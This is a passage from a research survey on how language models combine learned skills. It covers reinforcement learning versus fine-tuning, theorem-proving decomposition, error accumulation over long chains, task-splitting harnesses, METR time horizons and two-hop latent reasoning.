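Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. It produced plenty of shortcuts too, but many of them broke the rules. A successful attempt can contain a bad step that happened to do no harm, and rejection fine-tuning imitates that step along with the rest. GRPO also looks at the failures. Within a group of attempts at one problem, the direction in which it pushes a given step depends on

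share of successful attempts containing the step − share of failed attempts containing it

Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in one of two successes and in both of two failures. Its rate in successes minus its rate in failures is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, whereas rejection fine-tuning would train the model to use it. This gives some support to the idea that reinforcement learning did so much better than rejection fine-tuning on Yuan and colleagues' string functions because it learns from failures.

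However, problems that fit within the limit made up 60% of the reinforcement-learning mixture, and the pretrained model could already solve half of the test problems of that kind within 64 attempts. Pretraining had also consisted of chains in which each step worked on the result of the previous one. When the researchers kept a similar proportion of reducing steps in pretraining but made them less likely to follow one another, reinforcement learning produced shortcuts to a lesser extent. The model therefore needed to have seen the rules in sequence, as well as having practised them individually.

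The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. After fine-tuning on removing one gate at a time, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fit within a length limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning let it solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It had learned, for instance, that X XOR (Y XOR Y) is X, because Y XOR Y is always false. The new ability extended slightly beyond the training problems, as the model also simplified X OR (Y XOR Y) correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required that shortcut. But in 11 chances it never reduced (X AND Y) OR X to X, which rests on a different idea.

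Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that fine-tuning taught models to combine basic operations and reinforcement learning added little. Their models, of 4B to 32B parameters, saw examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation, and had to write a short program that performed it using a library of 119 operations. Before fine-tuning, the base model solved none of the problems in 64 attempts.

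Ma and Anand checked whether a composed example requires composition. Mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which the library offers as a single operation. Rotating and recolouring a grid takes two operations, because no single operation does both. They call a program irreducible if no shorter one does the same thing, and they chose the visible grids so that no shorter program would fit them.

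The 8B model scored 18.3% at pass@64 on new two-step problems after training on examples that met both conditions. It scored 6.9% after training on irreducible programs with ordinary grids, and less than 1% after training on reducible programs. With 250 good examples the score reached 33.6%, and the successes covered 139 different pairs of operations, too many to be explained by memorising a few pairs. Training on many composed problems can therefore still teach very little composition if the model can solve them with a single step.

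Reinforcement learning did not help a model that had been trained only on single steps. After training on two-step examples, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 by 2.1 percentage points but made no difference at 256 attempts or more, and scores on three- and four-step problems stayed flat. Adding 500 three-step examples mainly helped on three-step problems, where the score rose from 1.0% to 10.6%, while the score on four-step problems rose from 1.4% to 2.4%.

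### How much the starting point explains

How often a model could solve the whole problem before reinforcement learning explains the failures fairly well. Qu's two Qwen models, the unseeded model in *Select and Improve* and Ma and Anand's single-step model all started with few or no genuine solutions to the whole problem, and none of them improved. This also resolves much of the conflict between *Select and Improve* and Yuan and colleagues, whose model could already solve some pairs of functions before it practised them.

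The successes suggest that to learn to solve a problem, a model needs occasional success on some problem that uses the same procedure, though not necessarily on that one. In the grammar experiment, the hardest problems had no observed solutions, but easier ones in the same training run did, and the shortcuts the model learned on those carried over to the hardest. Gemma had solved only 0.3% of its training problems.

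Starting success rates do not explain why Ma and Anand saw such small gains once their models could combine two steps. The models that learned from good examples had starting pass@64 scores of 17% to 25%. Qu's Qwen3-1.7B with 100 composed examples started in the same range, at 18%, but gained 30 points.

The variety of operations is a likely reason. All of Qu's problems use the same two operations, so solving one is practice for the rest. A library of 119 operations allows up to 14,161 ordered pairs, and solving a problem that needs one pair may do little to help the model find the pair another problem needs. Each further step multiplies the possible sequences by as much as 119, which would also explain why the ability did not extend to longer sequences. The grid task partly tests search, whereas the string and arithmetic tasks mostly test carrying out known steps. Researchers could check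 this explanation by adding more operations to Qu's task while using composed examples to hold the starting success rate fixed. If the gains shrank as the number of operations grew, variety would be the better explanation.

### Training on the pieces of an unsolved problem

If a model never solves a problem, a developer can create a training signal in several ways. One is to show the model composed solutions first, as in Qu's experiment. Another is to grade the failed attempts. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* proposes ranking them by how uncertain the model was early in its answer, so that a group of attempts provides a training signal even if all of them fail. A third way, the closest to training on parts, is to split the problem into pieces that the model can solve.

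Theorem proving suits this approach especially well. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write proofs in a formal language and a program checks every step. Lean also accepts an unfinished proof in which the word `sorry` marks a gap. A mathematician who wants to show that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n could write down three claims: that n = 2k + 1 for some k, that n² − 1 therefore equals 4k(k + 1), and that k(k + 1) is even. If `sorry` stands in for the proof of each claim, Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the three claims before any of them is proved.

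Proving claims separately can take far fewer attempts than proving them all at once. Suppose a model proves each of three claims in 5% of its attempts. It would prove all three in a single attempt only once in 8,000 tries. If it works on them separately and keeps each proof that succeeds, it needs about 20 attempts per claim, or 60 altogether.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, built a training method on this idea:

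1. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, reasons about a theorem in ordinary language and writes a Lean outline with a `sorry` after each intermediate claim.
2. A smaller 7B model, specialised in proving, tries to fill each gap. It may use the earlier claims as assumptions.
3. If it fills every gap, a program assembles the pieces into a complete proof of the original theorem.
4. The researchers attach this proof to DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning and use the result as a training example.

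The researchers assembled hundreds of complete proofs, keeping only those for theorems that the 7B model had failed to prove in one piece. They also turned the intermediate claims into separate training problems, some with the earlier claims supplied and some without. They trained a 671-billion-parameter model on the assembled proofs and many shorter ones before starting reinforcement learning.

During reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise, with 32 attempts at each theorem. Ren and colleagues included only theorems that the fine-tuned model could already prove sometimes. Fine-tuning on full proofs assembled from solved parts had earlier taken the model from never proving such theorems to sometimes proving them. Although the model could prove the parts, its full proofs tended to drift away from the planned claims early in training. A penalty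 for leaving claims out improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

With up to 32 attempts per theorem, the finished model proved 82.4% of the 244 test theorems in MiniF2F, a benchmark drawn largely from school competitions. With up to 8,192 attempts, it proved 88.9%. It also solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university competition. These were the best results at the time, but they depend on the whole training recipe, including the very large base model, so they don't measure how much splitting the problems contributed.

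Two features of the method make it hard to copy elsewhere. Lean guarantees that the pieces fit, so an error like the lost carry in block-by-block addition can't spoil the result, and a strong model supplied the outline, which is often the difficult part. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), a later theorem-proving project, tried prompting for such outlines and reported consistently low success rates. It calls improving the splitting itself with reinforcement learning an open question. As a compromise for theorems that stay unsolved, it suggests putting some intermediate claims or part of a proof in the prompt and letting the model complete the rest.

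*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) applies the idea outside formal proofs. A teacher model receives a problem that the model being trained has not solved, along with a verified solution. It identifies the skills the problem requires and writes two or three easier problems that together teach them. As a check, a model then attempts the original problem after seeing the easier ones with their solutions.

The easier problems are independent of each other, so none of them gives practice in using one result to get the next. A model that is composition-limited in Qu's sense could master all of them and still fail the original problem. The check offers some protection against this, because easier problems that leave out something essential are less likely to help. But a model that succeeds when shown worked solutions may still fail without them, so the real test is whether it starts to solve the original problem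 after training only on the easier ones.

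## Longer chains and new structures

A model that can combine two or three steps may still fail when a task needs fifty or a thousand. Some of the reasons have little to do with combining skills, so researchers need to test length separately from new combinations.

### Why long chains fail

The simplest reason is that small errors accumulate. The product baseline already allows for this, but models often do worse than it predicts.

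Sinha and colleagues measured the shortfall with their running-total task. In each turn the model received one word and gave the new total, without writing any reasoning. They tested seven open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% success rate within 15 turns. Under the product baseline, that would mean an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

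However, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct whenever the model properly updated its own previous total, right or wrong. To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model sees. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so a long record by itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they put more wrong answers into the record.

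They call this second effect self-conditioning. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in a likely way, and a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more mistakes. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, the length of the record hardly reduced accuracy, at least up to 100 turns, but wrong answers in the record still led to more mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Leaving their earlier reasoning out of the record may also have helped them handle each turn independently. Showing ordinary models only the most recent turns also helped, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on older turns.

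A model can also lose track of the current state. The same models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add a given number to a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up the number. This supports the view that combining steps is difficult in itself, although larger models did better without being trained specifically to do it.

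The last cause is that a long task can take a model beyond the positions it saw in training. A transformer uses each token's position in the text, and training on short texts gives it no practice with later positions. Anil et al. studied this in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022). A main result of *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) is that a longer version of a familiar task is often unfamiliar input to the model.

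This problem depends on the amount of text, not the number of steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, point out that researchers often confuse the two. A question about a long book can take few steps but a lot of text, whereas a model can work through thousands of steps with very little text if a program keeps only the latest total.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models managed more than six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and the task is far simpler than most real work, where an agent has many possible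 actions and more than one plan may be right.

There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that the cause resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

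### Training on chains of increasing length

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested whether practice on short chains extends to longer ones. They used school mathematics problems from GSM8K and, like Xu and colleagues, made the answer to one problem a number in the next. In their example, a babysitter who is paid $12 an hour works for 50 minutes and earns $10. In the second problem, Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the price, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents, so she still needs $5. The third problem uses that 5 as the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year.

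They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning in five stages of 200 steps, from single problems up to chains of five. The reward depended only on the final answer. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with one trained only on single problems using the same amount of computation. The last column shows the first score of the model trained in stages, multiplied out for longer chains.

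| Problems in the chain | Original model (%) | Trained on single problems (%) | Trained in stages (%) | Product baseline after stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 58.5 | 73.9 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 36.4 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 18.8 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 47.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 40.4 |

Single-problem training made the model better at single problems but hardly changed its performance on chains. To account for this, Motwani and colleagues write the chance that everything is still correct after problem j as

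s(j) = p × σ(j) × s(j − 1)

p is the success rate on a single problem, and σ(j) is the chance that the model also handles what the chain adds at position j, such as carrying the right value forward. The scores for pairs imply that σ(2) rose from 0.51 to 0.79 with training in stages, while p rose only from 0.83 to 0.86. Most of the improvement on pairs therefore came from something other than solving single problems better. Xu and colleagues' results could not establish this.

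Skill at combining problems may not be the whole explanation, because replacing a number also changes the problem. The original model may have known how to solve many GSM8K problems as published, and new numbers can make the arithmetic more awkward. Testing that model on the altered problems one at a time would show how much the new numbers matter.

Training on chains of five problems also didn't help the model much with longer chains. It solved 3.5% of chains of six and 2.2% of chains of eight. Both results are better than the original model's, which solved none, but far below the product baseline.

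The order of training mattered a good deal. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on a random mixture of all five lengths solved only 12.7% of pairs, fewer than before training. A model trained only on chains of five solved 1.5% of them, because the original model solved so few that it rarely earned a reward. Training in stages up to length four had already raised the success rate on chains of five to 9.2%, so the model earned rewards more often when the last stage began. In Motwani and colleagues' mathematical model, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length when training directly on full-length chains, but linearly when the length increases in stages.

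They also tested chains of six to eight with up to 128 attempts per problem. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on GSM8K soon lost its lead over the original model as the number of attempts grew, which is what Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The model trained in stages stayed well ahead of the original, even at 128 attempts. This is good evidence that it learned to find solutions that were previously out of practical reach.

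Some of the improvement carried over to tests that weren't chains of school problems. The score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after ordinary training on GSM8K. On the 2024 AIME it rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, which is fewer than two extra problems out of 30. The largest gain was in propositional logic, where the score rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. Scores rose by about three points on each of two tests that require finding information in very long texts, and fell slightly on geometry.

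### Separating length from structure

A chain of six problems has the same structure as a chain of five, so *h1* provides little evidence about whether a model can arrange familiar skills in a new way. Park and colleagues used Countdown to test this ability separately from length generalisation. They count success with more starting numbers than in training as length generalisation, and success with an unfamiliar solution tree but no more numbers than in training as combining skills in a new way.

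Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers. The usual way of generating such puzzles produces far more additions than divisions, so a model could score well by learning a few easy patterns. To avoid this, they chose the pattern first, then found numbers to fit it, which made all patterns about equally common.

The models extended what they had learned to puzzles with more numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the 7B model solved 98% of puzzles with four numbers, 75% with five and 45% with six. The 1.5B model solved slightly fewer, at 94%, 68% and 41%.

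To test new structures, the researchers removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern built from it. The original model could write expressions with these patterns, but very rarely wrote one that solved the puzzle it was given. After training on the other patterns, the 1.5B model began to use the missing one correctly, first with three numbers and then in its four-number extensions. The training puzzles still included close relatives such as A ÷ B − C, so the model may have needed only to swap one operation for another, but it did not need to practise the exact pattern.

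The shape of the tree had a clear effect on difficulty. Each of these solutions uses four numbers and three operations, with the main division splitting them differently:

- balanced: (7 + 5) ÷ (6 − 2) = 3
- left-heavy: (2 × 5 + 8) ÷ 6 = 3
- right-heavy: 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24

The table shows how often an answer of each shape was correct when a model gave one.

| Shape, with division as the main operation | 1.5B (%) | 3B (%) | 7B (%) |
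|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| Left-heavy | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Right-heavy | 61 | 76 | 80 |

The models mastered balanced trees before the deeper, unbalanced ones. A balanced tree with four numbers has two layers of operations, the same as a tree with three numbers, while the left-heavy and right-heavy trees have three layers. Depth doesn't explain why right-heavy trees are harder than left-heavy ones. Park and colleagues suggest that they are harder because the model writes from left to right. In the right-heavy example, the model has to write "8 ÷" before the complicated part that makes dividing 8 a good idea.

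The order was different with supervised fine-tuning, so the puzzles themselves are probably not the whole explanation. However, the weakness shrank in larger models. When subtraction was the main operation, the 7B model was correct slightly more often on right-heavy trees (86%) than on left-heavy ones (84%), which makes it hard to regard the difficulty of looking ahead as a fixed limit.

Park and colleagues found a similar preference in a theorem-proving model. In its supervised training data, the harder part came last in 35% of the proofs that split into two parts. After reinforcement learning, it came last in 29% of the proofs the model wrote for the same theorems. They could not test the model as it was just before reinforcement learning, so some of the change may have had other causes.

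The three shapes need the same number of operations, so the number of steps cannot predict which one a model will get right. The coverage bound has the same limitation when applied using only the number of steps. Two tests of "ten-step problems" can therefore give quite different results, and a model that extends a simple chain from ten steps to fifty may still do poorly on a short problem whose parts fit together awkwardly.

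### When an outer program does the splitting

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by having the software around the model, called a harness, split the task, send each piece to the model in a separate call and combine the results. *Least-to-Most Prompting* (Zhou et al., 2023), an early example, used separate calls for the sub-problems and enabled models to solve longer and harder problems without further training.

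*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this to an extreme with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. When leading models had to write the whole solution in one answer, their success rate collapsed beyond five or six disks, or about 60 moves.

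The harness used by Meyerson and colleagues asks for one move at a time. Each call to the model contains the current position, the previous move and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The harness repeats the call until one reply has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong reply, the vote picks the right move with probability

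1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

If each reply is right 99.9% of the time and the winning move needs a lead of three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a perfect solution is 99.9%. Without voting, that chance would be practically zero. If each reply is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes gives only about a one in three chance of a perfect solution, but a lead of four gives 99%.

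The harness solved the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which was not quite true. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The harness also discarded replies that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning and tended to be wrong in the same way.

Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely improved the running total of a 12-billion-parameter model. One likely reason is that all the votes in a turn followed the same long record, so earlier mistakes in it could affect them all. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, each call receives only the current position.

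The million-step result shows what a system can do when the steps are small and known in advance. A short conventional program could also solve the puzzle. The result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini can solve a million-step problem, because the researchers supplied the strategy and ordinary software kept track of everything between calls. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and leave open how many important problems people or models can divide into such simple steps.

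Zhang and colleagues train the model to decide how to split the task. In their main harness, the Recursive Language Model, the long input stays in a file. A coordinating model writes code that reads parts of the file and sends them to further calls of the model. For example, if the task is to label thousands of short entries and summarise the labels, the code can send the entries in small batches and combine the replies. The coordinator can use almost the same code for ten times as many entries, and each call still receives a short, familiar request.

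They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Training counted only the coordinator's part of the work. With the harness, performance on the long versions closely followed performance on the short ones. Without it, the model often did better on the short versions but improved less on the long ones. A simpler harness that could run code but not call the model again did well when code alone could solve the task, but did worse when every piece of text needed a judgement.

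The skill did not transfer reliably to different tasks. On eight harder sets of problems with very long inputs, training on the short tasks raised the average score with the harness from 15.3% to 22.3%, but the same model scored 22.6% without the harness. The harness relies on the model to divide the work, so it helps little if the model does this badly. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 46.1% with the harness and 30.5% without it, and training on the short tasks added only 2.4 points.

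Zhang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 design artificial tasks that could be divided in the same ways as the eight sets of problems. In some of them, prepared answers replaced the further calls, so the newer model practised coordinating without anyone having to solve the pieces. Fine-tuning, mostly on these coordination records, raised the newer model's average from 46.1% to 58.5%. Training on parts succeeded here, but a stronger model had worked out how to divide the problems, using the target tasks as a guide.

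Another experiment shows that the coordinator can also fail on a long chain. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 tasks that the fine-tuned model solved 97.5% of the time and put them into random sequences of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. The model finished only 55.2% of the sequences, compared with a product baseline of 90%, even though the harness allowed two attempts at each task. The baseline is probably a little too high, because the researchers selected tasks the model had already done well on, but this could hardly explain the whole gap.

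After more fine-tuning, the model learned to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the harness. It then finished 77.5% of the sequences. Merely suggesting this method in the prompt had lowered the rate to 47.2%, so the method helped only after the model was trained to use it.

### How long a task agents can now finish

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates each AI agent's "time horizon", which is how long people take on tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Lee gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours, up from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023.

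METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If errors simply accumulated at a constant rate, each doubling would require the error rate per step to halve.

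The estimates for the longest tasks are very uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show where it would fail. At that time, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The November update added much longer tasks.

Human time is also a poor substitute for a count of steps, because a week of work may contain many dependent steps or a few difficult ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased as human time went from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An agent's score also depends on both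 its harness and its model, and Chen and colleagues regard dividing credit between the two as one of the main unsolved measurement problems in the field.

Progress is less clear on work that a program cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task in the November update had models design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a related criticism using OpenAI's data on work inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had suggested.

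## What writing out the intermediate steps changes

A model can often combine two steps only if it is allowed to write down the first result. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, models could add up far longer lists when they wrote out their reasoning, and doing so can make a similar difference with only two steps.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models facts about invented people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. A model that reasons in writing can first write that Russ is married to Hay. With Hay's name in the text, the rest of the task is much like answering a question about Hay alone. A model that must answer immediately has to identify both Hay and Showing before it produces its first word.

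The structure of a transformer makes this harder. Text passes through a fixed series of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Suppose a model retrieves the name of Russ's spouse, Hay, in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10. By the time the model has the name, the computation is already past the layer that could use it. If the model writes the name down, the name goes through all the layers from the start, including layer 10.

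### Joining two facts silently

In 2022, Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models with questions about celebrities and general knowledge, and found that the models often failed to combine two facts they could recall separately. Their "compositionality gap" is the share of questions for which a model gets both single steps right but the combination wrong. This measure differs from the composition gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the same kind of failure in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

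Questions about real people are an imperfect test, because a model may have read the answer to the whole question during pretraining. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on a random network of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained all 40,000 single facts, plus two-step facts derived from 95% of them. A two-step fact is like "Barack's wife was born in 1964", which follows from his wife's name and her year of birth. There were about seven two-step facts for each single fact.

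The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, but up to then it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the same facts. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy on these questions became almost perfect. Researchers call such late generalisation "grokking". On questions built from the other 5% of facts, which the model had seen only individually, accuracy was still zero after 2 million training steps.

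The model's performance on new questions depended on the number of two-step examples per fact. With 18 examples per fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more facts at the same ratio did not have this effect.

Wang, Yue and colleagues traced the calculation through the trained model. Its lower layers looked up the first fact and its upper layers the second, so any fact used in the second step needed another copy in the upper layers. Training does not push a model to store that copy unless the fact appears as a second step. Using the same weights in several layers might fix this. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) notes that models of this kind have combined facts correctly in unseen cases after very long training, but finds that late generalisation does not prove a model has learned a general procedure.

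Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used similar data but tested the first and second steps separately. Their model first memorised its training data, then learned to combine facts that it had practised in combinations. Much later, it learned to use facts seen only singly as the first step, but it never learned to use them as the second. Even a fact it had practised as a first step failed as a second step unless it had also appeared as a second step in training.

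They explain the difference by the order in which a transformer reads. Their questions have the form "Russ, spouse, birthplace". When the model reaches "spouse", it has read the same text as in the single question "Russ, spouse", so practice on the single fact also trains the first half of the longer question. In the second half, the model has to start from its internal representation of Russ's spouse, Hay, instead of the word "Hay". Single facts give no practice at this, so the bound from He and colleagues gives no guarantee here.

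Transfer to the first step was also fragile, appearing when 80% of the facts had occurred in combinations but not when 50% or 30% had. A model trained only on two-step questions, without the single facts, still learned to answer new two-step questions, though adding the single facts made it learn sooner.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned larger, pretrained models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) on 693 chains like the one from Russ to Showing. For 450 chains, the training data contained both the single facts and the two-step question, answered once directly and once with written reasoning. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts. Each item appeared in 30 phrasings, for a total of 68,580 question-answer pairs.

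All four models learned the single facts and answered most of the new two-step questions correctly when they wrote out the intermediate steps. Without those steps, they did no better than chance. In the two open models, the correct answer was hardly more probable than an answer taken at random from another question.

Layer order could not fully explain this failure, because about half the pairs of facts should have been in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, and the model still failed.

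In the same study, models could combine two facts without writing out the intermediate steps when both facts appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They also often succeeded when they had learned one of the facts in pretraining. For example, a model that had just learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The models therefore failed completely only when both facts were new and learned from separate documents.

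*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (November 2026) attributes the problem to the way fine-tuning stores a fact. Fine-tuning stores it as an answer to produce, but the second step needs it as an entity the model can look up. When the researchers stored facts in that form, the model combined them more often than it combined facts it already knew. This suggests that developers can fix at least part of the problem without making the model write out intermediate steps.

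Balesni and colleagues found that leading models still did better on real-world facts with written reasoning, though the difference may shrink as models grow. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models to follow chains of two to four facts without writing out the steps. The number of layers required grew linearly with the number of steps, and the amount of data grew exponentially. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that even with both facts in the prompt, models tend to guess when it also contains irrelevant statements.

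These experiments are strong evidence that mastering the sub-problems is not enough for a model to solve the full problem when it can't write out the intermediate steps. They are much weaker evidence about a model that can, because once it has written down the result of the first step, the second step is close to a task it has already practised.

### How the solutions to parts are written

Written reasoning helps only if the model continues after the first part, and training on separate skills may teach it to stop there.

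Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, tried to prevent this without showing the model any combined solutions. In some training examples, they put a string of random letters between the question and its solution, with markers around each. The letters stand in for earlier reasoning, so the model learns to begin a solution after other text. At test time, a program inserts the marker for an earlier part, lets the model write, then inserts the marker for the last part and lets it continue.

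One combined task is to find the letter after a given one and multiply its character code by a number. For "a" and 3, the next letter is "b", whose code is 98, so the answer is 294. The table compares ordinary solutions with Yin and colleagues' "composable" format on Qwen2.5-7B. "Joint" means one model learned both skills. "Merged" means two models learned one skill each, and the researchers then combined the two models' weight changes.

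| Combined task | Ordinary, joint (%) | Composable, joint (%) | Ordinary, merged (%) | Composable, merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter and multiplication | 3.6 | 96.3 | 70.4 | 95.4 |
| Joining letters and next letter | 60.9 | 63.3 | 54.8 | 19.2 |
| Joining letters and multiplication | 72.1 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Literary and rhetorical devices | 42.0 | 49.0 | 29.8 | 39.6 |

On the string task in the first row, 98.9% of the model's answers contained the reasoning for both skills with the composable format, compared with none under ordinary joint training. The format made little difference to the other string tasks under joint training, and it made one merged model much worse.

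If the same habit explains why Yuan and colleagues' model ignored nesting, supporters of the first view could argue that the model had mastered the parts in an unsuitable format. The evidence for this is limited, because Yin and colleagues' program specified how many parts the model should write and when to start the next one. The model still had to choose the right skill and use the earlier result, but it didn't have to decide to continue.

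The gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42.2% of the MATH problems when given a few examples, 44.6% after training on ordinary solutions to single-skill problems, and 46.5% after training on composable solutions. On problems that need five skills, training on composable solutions gave slightly worse results than training on ordinary ones.

The format also affected what models learned from combined problems. Yin and colleagues gave merged versions of Llama 2 7B up to 500 combined problems with answers but no written solutions, then fine-tuned them on their own correct attempts. On the next-letter and multiplication task, the composable version's score rose from 16% to 72%, while the ordinary version's fell from 2% to zero. The composable version had more correct attempts to learn from, which fits the finding that later training depends on the model already solving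 some of the problems.

Putting examples of single operations in a prompt can lower accuracy on problems that combine them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used one symbol for replacing words with their opposites and another for swapping two words. With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". Raising the number of examples of each single operation from 2 to 30 lowered a 13B Llama model's average accuracy on combined problems by 7.5%. Models often copied one kind of example and carried out only that operation. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote the examples as complete solutions with some steps marked as missing, which showed where each operation belonged.

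### Shortened reasoning

Generating written steps takes time and money, so developers often train models on shortened solutions. *Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model loses when several steps are combined into one. Its problems are chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications in which each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. For example, starting with 4, adding 5 and then multiplying by 3 gives 27, which leaves a remainder of 4.

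An "explicit" solution writes both steps, 4 + 5 = 9 and 9 × 3 = 4. A "composed" solution writes (4 + 5) × 3 = 4, which names both operations but leaves out the 9. An "implicit" solution also leaves out the first operation. The researchers trained models of 0.5B to 14B parameters on chains of 8, 16 and 24 operations and tested them on chains of 32 to 104. The more operations each step combined, the more training the models needed to reach the same accuracy.

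When data were scarce, repeating 6,000 composed solutions 64 times gave better results than using them once. Repeating implicit solutions made results worse, probably because the models memorised them.

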